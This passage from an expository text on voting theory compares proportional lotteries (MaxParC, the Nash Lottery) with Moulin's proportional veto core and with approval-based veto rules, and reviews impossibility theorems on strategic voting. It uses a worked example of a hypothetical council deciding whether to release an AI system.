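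The two propositions share the following assumptions, which the council was built to fit. Every faction values its favourite at 1 and the other two favourites at 0. Everyone values Z at *v*(Z), which is below 1. F1 and F2 both value Y at *v*(Y), also below 1, and F3 values it at 0. F1 is at least as large as F2. *v*(Z) is greater than the largest faction's share of the voters (0.8 against 0.55 in the council), so everyone prefers Z to the benchmark lottery.

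- **Proposition 2** adds the premise that Z is worth at least as much as *v*(Y) times the combined share of F1 and F2. There is then a strong equilibrium in which Z wins for certain. In the council, 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is less than 0.8.
- **Proposition 3** removes Z from the menu. Its premise is that *v*(Y) is greater than the larger faction's share of the F1–F2 alliance. There is then a strong equilibrium in which Y's chance equals the combined share of F1 and F2, and F3's favourite gets the rest. In the council, 55/80 = 0.6875, which is less than 0.9, so Y gets 80% and N gets 20%.

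The proof of Proposition 2 uses ballots that rate the favourite at 100, Z at 1 and everything else at 0. All three factions together can't improve on Z, because Z has the highest total value, 80 points against 72 for Y. A smaller alliance can take probability away from Z only if one of its members stops approving it. Everyone outside the alliance then stops too, and their ballots go to their own favourites, which are worth nothing to the alliance. The alliance can then distribute only its own members' ballots.

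| Who withdraws | Ballots they control | Average value per member, at most |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 55 | 0.55 |
| F2 | 25 | 0.25 |
| F3 | 20 | 0.20 |
| F1 and F2 | 80 | 0.72 |
| F1 and F3 | 75 | 0.60 |
| F2 and F3 | 45 | 0.36 |

None of these reaches 0.80. The alliance of F1 and F2 comes closest by putting all its ballots on Y, which the premise of Proposition 2 is meant to rule out. The alliance cannot beat Z because Y would have to be worth more than 1 to F1 and F2, and no option is worth that much. If Z were worth only 0.7, however, they would do better by acting without F3.

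Proposition 3 works in a similar way. If one member of F1 or F2 withdraws from Y, 21% of the voters no longer approve it and everyone else's condition fails. F1 would then get 0.55 and F2 0.25, instead of 0.72 each. The two factions could also agree to put all 80 of their ballots on R, but R is worth only 55 points to them in total, compared with 72 for Y. F3 cannot raise N's chance above 20% unless members of another faction give up some of their own chances.

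Both results hold even though F1 has 55% of the voters in this council. F1 could impose R under any majoritarian rule, but under MaxParC it does best by supporting Z.

The appendix to the earlier paper by Heitzig and Simmons goes further by allowing any number of factions and considering groups of individual voters from any mixture of factions, such as ten members of F1 acting with five members of F3. It proves that no such group gains by abandoning a full compromise. The proof covers the ballots in the council's table, which also support Y in case Z fails.

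These results describe equilibria, which voters have no reason to leave, but they don't guarantee that voters will reach them. Other equilibria exist, including one in which everybody supports only their favourite.

The results also weaken when a council contains several separate compromises. Heitzig and Simmons give an example with six voters in four factions, whose sizes are one, two, two and one. The first two factions share a compromise worth 0.75 to each of their members, and the last two share a different one. If each pair supports its compromise, each compromise has a 50% chance and everyone gets 0.375. But the two middle factions can do better by also approving each other's favourites. Those favourites then have four approvals each, against three for each compromise, and the middle factions' ballots are split equally between them. The middle factions get about 0.46 and the outer ones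 only 0.125.

This pact is fragile because either middle faction can betray the other. If one secretly drops its approval of its partner's favourite, it gets about 0.79 and leaves the other with 0.125. The original ballots are therefore still stable in the weaker sense that no group can gain from a joint change its own members would stick to. Heitzig and Simmons conjecture that such equilibria, with broad compromises, exist under fairly general conditions.

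### Proofs and conjectures

The table compares what Heitzig and colleagues prove about MaxParC with what they know about the Nash Lottery.

| Property | MaxParC | Nash Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every group power in proportion to its size | proved | proved |
| Never elects an option if everyone rates another one higher | proved | proved |
| Raising one option's rating never helps another option | proved | false |
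| Removing an option never lowers another option's chance | proved | false |
| Removing an option that had no chance changes nothing | proved | conjectured |
| Has a strong equilibrium with a full compromise | proved for three factions | conjectured |
| Has a strong equilibrium with a partial compromise | proved for three factions | conjectured |

Groups have proportional power because any group can rate one option at 100 and everything else at 0. Each of its ballots then elects that option if the official draws it, whatever the other voters do. F3 can always secure a 20% chance of no release this way.

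MaxParC settles each option's approvals separately, and two results follow from this. If a voter raises the rating of Z, Z may gain approvals but no other option's approvals change, so the only possible effect on the draw is that some ballots switch to Z. If an option is removed, the ballots that would have elected it pass to other options, and no remaining option loses any. A faction therefore can't increase its favourite's chance by adding a decoy to the menu, although it sometimes can under the Nash Lottery.

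The efficiency result in the second row is weaker than it sounds because it is about voters' ratings, not what they want. Under MaxParC, voters use ratings to set conditions for their approval. In the council's table, F1 and F2 rate Y at 21 and Z at 1, although the two differ in value by only 0.1. Heitzig and Simmons treat only ratings of 0 and 100 as statements of preference and regard everything in between as strategic.

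Heitzig and colleagues also prove that MaxParC "almost surely" produces a certain winner, in the sense that if ratings were random numbers between 0 and 100, the probability that any of them was exactly 0 would be zero. Everyone would then approve every option, and the one with the highest average rating would win. This doesn't mean that councils would seldom need a draw, because real voters give many options a rating of exactly 0, and any faction that rejects every compromise makes the outcome depend on chance again.

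When everyone gives several options a positive rating, MaxParC chooses between them by average rating, as range voting does. If the council had two versions of Z that all the factions could accept, F1 could rate its preferred version at 100 and the other at 1, and its 55 members would outweigh the rest. Minorities would still be protected against options they reject, but they would not have an equal say over the details of a compromise they accept.

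The equilibrium results for the Nash Lottery remain conjectures because its count is harder to analyse. Heitzig and Simmons do show that if two equal factions each value the compromise more than half as much as their favourite, and both rate it at exactly 50, neither can gain by changing its rating. They expect the same to hold for more factions and for factions of unequal size, but have not proved it.

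## Is a proportional chance the same thing as a veto?

A proportional chance is weaker than a veto, which would let F3's 20 members reduce the chance of any kind of release to zero. If they insist on N, a rule with proportional power gives N at least a 20% chance, so the chance of a release is at most 80%. F3 can't lower that chance further on its own, because the other 80 voters can guarantee 80% to any release they agree on.

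The difference grows when the council votes repeatedly. Suppose it holds separate draws on three systems, and each time 80 members want a release and 20 don't. The probability that all three are released is 0.8³, or about 51%. If a developer can resubmit a system after losing a draw, the probability that it is still unreleased after three attempts is 0.2³, or 0.8%, whereas a veto could block it every time.

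A lottery also gives a chance to groups that others might want to stop. A single member who insists on R secures it a 1% chance, and the other 99 can't take that away. Heitzig and colleagues measure a group's effective power to bring about an outcome, whereas a veto is the power to block one.

### Striking off a share of the menu

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a way to share vetoes fairly among individual voters. Each voter adds one option to a list that already contains the status quo, and the voters then take turns striking off the option they like least. The list has one more option than there are voters, so exactly one is left, and it is nobody's worst. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, point out that the order of the voters can change the result and that the procedure works only when there is exactly one more option than voters.

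Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, gave the veto to groups instead. If there are *n* voters and *m* options, a group *T* may strike off

*v*(*T*) = ⌈*m*|*T*|/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where |*T*| is the number of voters in the group and the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks an option *c* if there are at least *m* − *v*(*T*) options that all its members prefer to *c*. They could then strike off everything else, including *c*, and be sure of an outcome they all like better. The options that no group blocks make up the **proportional veto core**.

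Peters (2023), in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, says more simply that a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the options. The formula gives groups slightly less, because a group needs strictly more than *q*/*m* of the voters to veto *q* of the *m* options. Otherwise, if there were only two options, two equal halves of a council could each veto the other's favourite, and nothing would be left.

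### Three menus

None of the work on Moulin's rule deals with AI releases, but its definitions are easy to apply to the council.

If the only options are "release" and "no release", a group needs more than half the voters to veto either one, so no minority can block a release. The proportional veto then amounts to majority rule. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* notes that, with two options, the same is true of every rule that meets the majority criterion.

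With ten options, a group of 20 can veto one, because 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. If nine of the options are different ways of releasing the system, F3 can veto the one it fears most, but the other eight remain. With one more member it could veto two. To veto all nine and make N certain, it would need more than 90 members. A group's veto power therefore depends on how finely the possibilities are divided into options, which also gives factions a reason to add more.

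With the council's five options, a group needs more than 20 voters for each option it strikes off. Only whole factions and alliances of factions need checking. All members of a faction have the same ranking, so adding the rest of a faction to a group gives the group more power without reducing what its members agree on.

| Group | Voters | Options it can strike off | Options its members must all prefer | What it blocks |
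|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 55 | 2 | 3 | L and N |
| F2 | 25 | 1 | 4 | R |
| F3 | 20 | 0 | 5 | nothing |
| F1 and F2 | 80 | 3 | 2 | N |
| F1 and F3 | 75 | 3 | 2 | nothing |
| F2 and F3 | 45 | 2 | 3 | R |
| Everyone | 100 | 4 | 1 | nothing |

The core is therefore Y and Z. F1 and F2 together come close to blocking Z, but they would need two options that both prefer to Z, and Y is the only one. F3 has 20 members, one too few for a veto. With 21 it could block R, which F2 already blocks. It would need 41 to block Y, which it ranks fourth.

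If Z is not an option, a group needs more than 25 voters for each option it strikes off. F1 can still strike off L and N. F2, with exactly 25 members, can no longer strike off R (general release) alone, but it can do so with F3, since both rank R last. No other alliance can block anything except N, so only Y is left. F3 gets no chance of N, whereas MaxParC would give it a 20% chance. But F3 still has some power, because F2 needed its help to strike off R.

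Without Y as well, F1 strikes off N, and F2 and F3 together strike off R. The limited release, L, then wins for certain. It is nobody's last choice, but 75 of the 100 voters place almost no value on it. Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so it treats a second choice that voters would gladly accept the same as one they can barely stand.

Ordinary voting rules make it harder to keep an option out than the proportional veto does. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* calculates how large a group must be to guarantee this when its members rank the options honestly. With four options, a group can be sure of excluding the one it ranks last if it has more than 25% of the voters under the proportional veto, more than 50% under instant-runoff voting or the Borda count, and more than 75% under plurality voting. A rule that elects the option with the fewest last places has the same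 25% threshold as the proportional veto. But if the group wants to exclude its two worst options, no share short of the whole electorate is enough under that rule, because members may split their last places between the two. Under the proportional veto, the group needs more than 50%.

Whether a minority should have this power depends on what the group is deciding. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 who rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The proportional veto selects *b*. That makes sense if the options are meeting times, because most people could attend *b* but the hall would be half-empty for *a*. But if they are presidential candidates, there is a good case for *a*, since 60% of the public would constantly challenge *b*. A release decision resembles both, because the people it affects can't opt out, and a developer and a regulator have to carry out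 whatever the council decides.

### Why something always survives

Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. His procedure, **voting by veto tokens**, shows why. It replaces each option with many copies and gives every voter the same number of tokens, each of which destroys one copy. Voters use their tokens in a fixed order, always on the option they like least among those that still have copies. Any option with a copy left at the end wins.

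For the council, every option could have 501 copies and every member 25 tokens. That makes 2,505 copies and 2,500 tokens, so five copies survive. In general, the organiser chooses the numbers so that the number of surviving copies equals the greatest common divisor of *m* and *n*, with enough copies for the rounding to give the right result.

An option that some group blocks can't have any surviving copies. Suppose a group blocks *c* because all its members prefer every option in a set *B* to *c*. As long as any copy of *c* remains, none of them spends a token on *B*. They spend all their tokens on the options outside *B*, and they have enough to destroy every copy of those options, including *c*. F2, for example, has 625 tokens, more than the 501 copies of R. F3 has 500, so even if it spends them all on one option, one copy remains.

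The order affects which member of the core wins. If F1 uses its tokens first, then F2, then F3, four copies of Z and one of Y survive, and Z and Y tie. If F3 goes first, then F2, then F1, all five surviving copies are of Y. F3 does worse by going first because it uses its tokens on R, which F2 would have removed anyway. According to Peters, an option belongs to the core exactly when it wins under some order of the tokens.

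Ianovski and Kondratev propose a way to avoid choosing an order for the vetoes. In their "veto by consumption", all voters eat away at their least favourite remaining option at the same time and at the same speed, and the last option to disappear wins. In the council, N disappears first, followed by R, L and Z, so Y wins. The fairest known way of using the vetoes therefore elects an option worth almost nothing to F3, although Z was worth 0.8 to everyone. The Nash Lottery and MaxParC would both have elected Z.

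A tie-breaking procedure of this kind is necessary because the core can be large. When Ianovski and Kondratev generated random rankings of five options by 100 voters, the core contained 57% of the options on average.

The council can also check an option without looking at any groups. Peters shows that an option is in the core if the council can assign every voter to an option they rank no higher than the one being tested, with the same number of voters assigned to each option. Here, each option must get 20 voters. Z passes because F3's members can go to Y, 20 members of F2 to R, and the remaining 60 voters to L, N and Z. R fails because F2 ranks it last, so all 25 of F2's members would have to go to R, which has room for only 20. A council could publish such an assignment as proof that its choice respected every group's veto.

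### The price of a veto

A rule that protects minorities may choose an option that is bad for the voters as a whole. Researchers measure this risk by treating voters and options as points in a space, where an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is. A rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio between the voters' total distance to its winner and their total distance to the best option. Rossi (2026) reports in *Regularizing the Veto Core* that no rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using chance, and that the ratio for the proportional veto core can reach 2*m* − 1 with *m* options, or 9 with five. These are worst cases, and a typical vote would turn out much better.

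A variant of the core achieves the optimal ratio of 3 by giving each option a weight equal to its share of first choices. A group then blocks an option if the group's share of the voters exceeds 1 minus the total weight of the options that all its members prefer to that option. This restores majority rule in the council. R has a weight of 0.55, so F1 can block every other option, and F2 and F3 together can't block R.

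Weights could also make a council more cautious. Suppose the council votes between release (R) and no release (N), and gives N a weight of 0.8 and R a weight of 0.2. Any group of more than 20% of the voters that prefers N can then block the release, while blocking N takes more than 80%. This is an ordinary supermajority rule that favours the status quo.

According to Rossi, researchers have applied the proportional veto core to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. In these cases, as with an AI release, a group may care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about getting its favourite. The idea also extends to choosing several items at once. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a university department adopting ten binding guidelines, where no group should have to live with too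 many that it strongly dislikes. A council drawing up a package of release conditions would face a similar problem. The paper proves that a fair package always exists, although checking whether a given package is fair is computationally hard in general.

### Vetoes from approval ballots

Moulin's rule needs complete rankings, and filling these in from approval ballots can give absurd results. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with four options, *a* to *d*, and three voters. The first voter approves *b* and *c*, the second approves *b* and *d*, and the third approves *c* and *d*. Each voter can strike off one option. If the filled-in rankings put *d* last for the first voter, *c* last for the second and *b* last for the third, the only option left is *a*, which nobody approves.

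They therefore base the veto on voters' flexibility, meaning the share of options each voter approves. Suppose every member of a group approves at least a share *s* of the options. If the group makes up more than a share 1 − *s* of the voters, it should be able to block any option that all its members reject. No rule can guarantee this to smaller groups for every set of ballots.

A simple rule achieves this bound for every value of *s*. Each voter gets *m* points of disapproval and divides them equally among the options they don't approve. The option with the fewest points wins. In a council of 100 with five options, the members hand out at most 500 points, so the winner gets at most 100. If 21 members approve everything except R, they give R 105 points, so it can't win.

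Unlike under Moulin's rule, the group's members don't have to agree on what they would prefer. With ten options, 20 members who all reject R can be sure of keeping it out if they each approve all nine other options. If they each approve only eight, they can't be sure, because their 20% share of the voters is not more than 1 − 0.8. Under ordinary approval voting, the group would need more than 1/(1 + *s*) of the voters, which is about 53% even if its members approve nine options out of ten.

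This rule does little for a faction that rejects everything but the status quo. If F3 approves only N on the five-option menu, it would need more than 80% of the voters for a guarantee. A council may see this as a good incentive to look for acceptable releases, but the rule offers no protection to people who sincerely believe that every release on the menu is dangerous. Halpern and colleagues warn that approving many options isn't always a sign of flexibility. If one party runs 20 candidates and another runs two, supporters of the first will look flexible just by voting for their own side.

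### When no option has consent

Moulin's rule always leaves an option available, however little support it has. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) instead ask which options society should consent to. Their examples include the guardrails of autonomous systems. Voters rate the options and say which ones they find acceptable. The result is a list of every option that has society's consent, which may be all of them or none. Someone else later chooses from the list.

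The Disapproval Veto Core is Moulin's rule with the added condition that voters can't help block an option they approve. This condition can only reduce the number of blocked options, so at least one option always remains, though it may be one that hardly anyone approves.

The **Approval-Weighted Veto Core** is stricter. It compares the size of the blocking group with the number of voters who approve the option, instead of with the whole electorate. The group blocks the option if none of its members approves it and

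|*S*| ÷ approvals > 1 − share of the options that all members prefer to it,

where |*S*| is the number of voters in the group. An option with no approvals fails automatically. The next table shows what share of the menu a group can exclude in the hardest case, when everyone outside the group approves the options it wants to exclude. The last row shows the effect of simply doubling every group's veto power.

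| Group's share of the voters | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval Veto Core | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 11% | 25% | 43% | 67% | 100% |
| Doubled veto power | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Small groups get little more than a proportional veto, but a group close to half the voters can exclude almost anything. As a result, at least half the voters approve of every option that receives consent. Doubling every group's veto power would also ensure this, but it would give the smallest groups twice as much power too.

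In a vote between release and no release, any group of more than a third of the voters can now block the release, though F3's 20 members would still be too few. If 66 members approve only R and 34 approve only N, each side blocks the other's option, so neither gets consent. In practice, the system would stay unreleased because that is the status quo.

Applied to the council's three menus, the rules give the following results if each faction approves the options it values at 0.8 or more:

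| Menu | MaxParC | Proportional veto core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five options | Z | Y and Z | Y and Z |
| Without Z | Y 80%, N 20% | Y | Y |
| Without Y and Z | R 55%, L 25%, N 20% | L | nothing |

When the factions have no compromise, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core selects nothing. F3 can block R by itself, since only 55 members approve R and 20/55 is more than one third. F1 blocks L and N. For a release decision, selecting nothing seems more sensible than selecting L, which only 25 members approve.

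On the full menu, somebody still has to choose between Y and Z. Dong and colleagues suggest a further filter that compares options in pairs and removes those that are clearly worse. If any option has unanimous approval, only unanimously approved options keep society's consent, so the council would be left with Z.

Rejecting every option can also be excessive. Dong and colleagues describe a case with more options than voters, where all voters but one approve each option except the last, which nobody approves. Moulin's rule selects that last option because each voter can strike off one of the others. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core rejects it too, leaving none. Dong and colleagues accept that a weaker form of minority protection, which would let all the popular options through, may be better in some applications. A small council choosing among many release plans could easily run into this problem.

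They also tested their rules on five datasets:

- 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable;
- 600 artificial elections;
- nine surveys about political elections;
- 60 cases about who should receive a kidney; and
- 60 about how self-driving cars should behave.

The Disapproval Veto Core often allowed options that fewer than half the voters approved. It allowed at least one such option in 52 of the 319 cases with AI answers, in all nine political surveys, and in every case about kidneys or cars. In the political surveys, the least popular option it allowed typically had only 4% approval.

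Accepting every option that at least half the voters approve caused the opposite problem. In 50 of the cases with AI answers, 115 of the artificial elections and 37 of the kidney cases, it let through an option that a minority should have been able to block under proportional veto power. This never happened in the political surveys or the cases about cars. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any dataset, but the paper proves that it can't, so the tests are more informative about how often the simpler rules fail. They also assume that voters are honest, and Dong and colleagues leave strategic voting as an open question.

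### What a fifth of the voters can secure

A council could try to combine the two protections by letting groups use their vetoes first and then holding a lottery over the remaining options. But on the menu without Z, Moulin's rule would leave only Y, so F3 would lose its 20% chance of N before the draw. The table shows what a minority of exactly 20% can secure under each rule alone if everyone else opposes it.

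| Rule | Can it stop a release in a yes-or-no vote? | What can it keep out if there are ten options? | What chance can it guarantee its favourite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | yes | everything except the status quo | 100% if its favourite is the status quo, otherwise none |
| Majority | no | nothing | none |
| Proportional lottery | no, but it can lower the chance to 80% | nothing for certain | 20% |
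| Proportional veto | no | one option | none |

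## Can strategic voters defeat these rules?

A group's proportional power is guaranteed however everyone else votes, so strategic voters can't take it away. But they can stop a compromise such as Z from winning, because Z needs enough support on the ballots and a faction can sometimes do better by hiding how much it likes Z. Several theorems show that no fair rule can remove this incentive completely.

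### Why honest rankings rule out compromise

With three or more options, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance either always elects one fixed voter's favourite or prevents some options from ever winning. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite found this result independently in the 1970s (Lederer 2025, *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*). Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers rules that use lotteries, assuming at least three options and voters who rank them without ties. An option is dominated if every voter ranks the same other option above it. The only strategyproof rules that never elect a dominated option are random dictatorships, which draw a voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's favourite. If all voters must count equally, the only such rule is Random Ballot.

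The strict form of strategyproofness used here requires that no voter can gain from submitting a false ranking, whatever values they place on the options, as long as those values fit their true ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) restates two properties that Gibbard derived from this standard. If a voter swaps two neighbouring options in their ranking, the one that moves up can't lose probability, and no third option's probability can change. To see why the second property holds, suppose that swapping the options in second and third place did change the favourite's probability. A voter who cared about almost nothing except the favourite would then submit whichever order helped it more, even if that order was false.

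A simple case shows how this excludes compromises. Suppose the menu is R, L and Z. One camp ranks them R, Z, L, and the other ranks them L, Z, R. Let *r* and *l* be the chances of R and L.

1. If the first camp moves L above Z, R's chance stays at *r*. Everyone now ranks L above Z, so Z has no chance and L has 1 − *r*.
2. If the second camp then moves R above Z, L's chance stays at 1 − *r*. Z is still dominated, so R has *r*.
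3. If the camps make the same moves in the opposite order, the same reasoning gives L a final chance of *l*.

Both routes end with the same ballots, so *l* = 1 − *r*. The original chances of R and L therefore add up to 1, which leaves Z with no chance of being chosen, even if every voter values it at 0.99.

Gibbard's theorem is about rankings, whereas the Nash Lottery and MaxParC use ratings, but neither rule is strategyproof. For example, if everyone rates Z at 10 under MaxParC, a single member of F2 can gain slightly by withdrawing support.

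### When voters only like or dislike options

Strategic voting is easier to prevent if voters merely like or dislike each option, because they have no reason to favour one liked option over another. Even then, Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong showed in 2005 that with at least five voters and 17 options, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof, treat all voters and all options alike, and give each of *n* voters a utility of at least 1/*n*. A rule is efficient if no other lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none than the one it chooses.

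They also conjectured that the same conflict would arise under a much weaker fairness condition, **positive share**, which requires only that every voter has some chance of getting an option they like. Brandt, Brandl and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2021). With at least four options and six voters, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and give every voter a positive share, even if it treats voters and options unequally.

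Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in a later presentation of the same work, outline a much shorter argument for rules that do treat voters and options alike. It needs only five voters. The following ballots fit their outline:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | *a* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *d* | *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* |
| After voter 5 lies | *a* | *a*, *c* | *a*, *d* | *b*, *c* | *b*, *d* |

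On the honest ballots, *b* and *c* are in identical positions, so they must have the same chance. Voter 4 likes only these two, so positive share requires that chance to be greater than zero. Voter 5 doesn't like *c* and so gets a utility below 1.

Voter 5 then claims to like *b* and *d*, which puts *c* and *d* in identical positions. If both had a positive chance, moving *c*'s chance to *a* and *d*'s to *b* would help voter 1 and, judging by the ballots, leave everyone else equally satisfied. An efficient rule must therefore give *c* and *d* no chance. All the probability goes to *a* and *b*, the two options voter 5 really likes, so the lie succeeds.

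Proving the full theorem required a computer. Efficiency and positive share depend only on which options have a chance of winning, not on how large those chances are, so the problem reduces to a finite number of cases. The proof starts from one set of six ballots and changes one ballot at a time, going through 386 sets of ballots before it returns to the start and contradicts its own assumption. The result holds even if a lie counts as successful only when it raises a voter's utility from zero to a positive amount, or from below 1 to exactly 1.

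Three familiar rules each achieve two of the three goals. The table also gives each rule's result for the second row of ballots above, assuming those ballots are honest.

| Rule | Result | Efficient | Strategyproof | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | *a* 100% | yes | yes | no |
| Conditional Utilitarian Rule | *a* 60%, *b* 20%, *c* 10%, *d* 10% | no | yes | yes |
| Nash rule | *a* 60%, *b* 40% | yes | no | yes |

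Approval voting gives nothing to voters 4 and 5. The Conditional Utilitarian Rule wastes probability on *c* and *d*, because a lottery with 70% on *a* and 30% on *b* would help voter 1 without hurting anyone. The Nash rule avoids both problems, but voter 5 gains from the lie. If voter 5 honestly reports liking *a* and *b*, the rule gives these options about 87% of the probability, and the lie raises this to 100%.

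MaxParC works exactly like the Conditional Utilitarian Rule if voters use only ratings of 0 and 100, so it can waste probability in the same way. The Conditional Utilitarian Rule is strategyproof only when voters either like or dislike each option, because factions with graded preferences can free-ride on Z.

### How much can a lie gain?

A small incentive to lie may not matter in practice, since a voter needs to know a lot about the other ballots to lie successfully. Aziz and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on approximate strategyproofness, measure this incentive with the **incentive ratio**, the largest factor by which any voter could multiply their utility by lying. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1, and the Nash rule has a ratio of 2. The Nash rule's limit of 2 also holds when voters rate the options, and no group can more than double every member's utility by lying.

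The proof works as follows for 100 voters, one of whom lies. Each voter's ratio is their utility after the lie divided by their utility before it. The 100 ratios can't add up to more than 100, because the Nash rule chose the best lottery for the honest ballots. The liar's ballot can shrink the product of the other 99 voters' utilities by at most a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Spread evenly over 99 people, that is a loss of about 1% each, so their ratios must add up to at least 98. The liar's ratio is therefore at most 2, which means lying can at most double their utility.

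An example with 20 voters shows how a voter can gain a lot by hiding an approval. Nine voters like only option A, and eight like B1, B2 and B3 equally. Each of the last three likes A and a different one of the B options. Average fair share entitles the eight to a total probability of at least 40% for the B options, so at least one of the last three has at most about a 73% chance of getting an option they like. If this is the voter who likes A and B1, they can gain by hiding their approval of A. B1, B2 and B3 still have nine supporters each, but one of B1's supporters now approves nothing else, and average fair share requires 55% for A and 45% for B1. The voter is now certain to get an option they like. The other eleven supporters of A are enough to secure its 55%, so this voter can determine which B option gets the rest. In larger versions of the example, the gain can be arbitrarily close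 to a factor of 2.

Therefore, no rule with average fair share can have an incentive ratio below 2. Aziz and colleagues prove the same bound for two other classes of rules, including efficient rules that meet a milder fairness condition and some basic requirements. Rules outside these classes can have lower ratios, but they have other drawbacks. For example, with ten options, a rule could follow the Nash rule with probability 1/11 and otherwise pick an option without using the ballots. Its ratio would be between 1.2 and 1.33, but the ballots would have little effect on the outcome.

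The paper also reports simulations with 100 voters and ten options, using three ways of generating approval ballots. For each set of ballots, the simulations searched for the best lie available to any voter. The table compares the Nash rule with the egalitarian rule and with two rules that let each voter direct an equal share of the probability.

| Rule | Largest possible gain | How often someone could gain | Average best gain |
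|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule | factor of 2 | 100% | 11–18% |
| Egalitarian rule | grows with the number of options | 97–100% | 73–74% |
| Fair utilitarian rule | grows with the number of voters | 70–92% | 10–17% |
| Maximum payment rule | grows with the number of voters | 89–99% | 29–152% |

Under the Nash rule, some voter could nearly always gain by voting strategically, but seldom by much. These results are for the voter with the most to gain, who also knows every other ballot, so they overstate a typical voter's incentive.

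The incentive ratio doesn't measure harm to others, however, which is considerable in the council. Suppose everyone rates the options honestly under the Nash Lottery except F1, which rates R at 100 and everything else at 0. The rule then gives R a 55% chance and Z 45%, whereas honest ratings from everyone would elect Z for certain. F1's expected value rises from 0.80 to 0.91, a gain of only 14%, while F2's and F3's each fall from 0.80 to 0.36.

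The minorities can prevent this by rating Z much lower than its true worth. If F2 rates Z at 25, F3 rates it at 20, and both give 0 to every other option except their favourites, F1's lie produces the benchmark lottery and F1 gets 0.55. Heitzig and colleagues use ballots of this kind to support their conjecture that the Nash Lottery has a strong equilibrium with a full compromise. Each faction rates Z at the percentage of voters it makes up. Z then ties with the benchmark lottery, and the tie-break selects Z. As with the conditions in MaxParC, voters protect the compromise by understating their support for it.

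### Lower standards of honesty

Another response to the impossibility theorems is to weaken strategyproofness. Brandt and Lederer count a lie as successful only if it would benefit every possible voter with the same true ranking, whatever values they attach to the options. This allows many more rules, including one that makes an option's chance proportional to the square of its number of first-place rankings. In a council choosing only among R, L and N, that rule would give R about 75%, L 15% and N 10%.

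Such a rule is less random than Random Ballot, but it halves F3's share and still gives Z no chance of winning if nobody ranks it first. Other rules that meet this weaker standard elect the option that beats every rival head to head whenever there is one. In the council that option is R, so the minorities would gain nothing from them.

If voters may rank options as equal, no rule that treats all voters and all options alike can be efficient and meet even this weaker standard when there are at least four voters and four options. Brandt and Lederer shortened the proof from 47 sets of rankings, too many to check comfortably by hand, to 13. They also show that if a rule must give all possible winners equal chances and never elect a dominated option, at most two fixed voters determine which options can win.

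Lederer takes a different approach and asks which voters a rule gives no reason to lie. One of his rules elects an option for certain if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise uses Random Ballot. It is safe for voters who satisfy

value of favourite − value of second choice ≥ *k* × (value of second choice − value of last choice).

Suppose the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0. If 90 first places out of 100 are enough to win outright, *k* is 10 and the second choice may be worth at most 1/11. If the rule allows only one dissenter, the limit is 1/2. Members of F1 and F2 value their second choice at 0.9, far above both limits.

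These rules can't be improved much. If voters barely distinguish between their two best options, no rule that avoids dominated options can both be strategyproof for them and guarantee an option a probability much higher than its share of first-place votes. Decisive rules are therefore safest from strategic voting when voters care about little besides their favourite, but a council that wants to find compromises hopes for voters who also value other options.

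### Several equilibria under MaxParC

MaxParC also has worse equilibria than the strong one in which Z wins for certain. In one of them, every council member rates their favourite at 100 and everything else at 0, which produces the benchmark lottery. A single member of F1 gains nothing by supporting Z. If they rate Z below 100, the condition for approval fails because nobody else approves Z. If they rate it at 100, Z gets one approval, but R has 55 and still wins if the official draws that member's ballot. If they also give up R, they only exchange an option worth 1 for one worth 0.8.

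A whole faction can't gain by changing its votes alone either. Its ballots already elect its favourite, and nothing it does changes the effect of the other factions' ballots, so factions can gain only by changing their votes together.

The first move is easy, however. A voter who rates Z at 1 approves it only if everybody else does, and so loses nothing by giving that rating while the others back only their favourites. A discussion or a test vote beforehand might be enough to bring the council to the better equilibrium.

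The more serious problem is that voters who offer generous terms may end up with a lopsided compromise. Suppose F2 refuses to approve Z, and F1 and F3 respond by rating Z at 26 so that it can take effect without F2. F2 then free-rides, as it could under the Conditional Utilitarian Rule. It gets 0.85 and has no reason to join the others. F1 and F3 get 0.60 each, and either would do worse by withdrawing. The next table lists this equilibrium and three others. In all four, voters also rate their favourites at 100 and all options not mentioned at 0.

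| Ballots | Value to F1 | Value to F2 | Value to F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates Z at 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Everyone backs only a favourite | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| F2 refuses Z; F1 and F3 rate it at 26 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| F1 refuses Z; F2 and F3 rate it at 56 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

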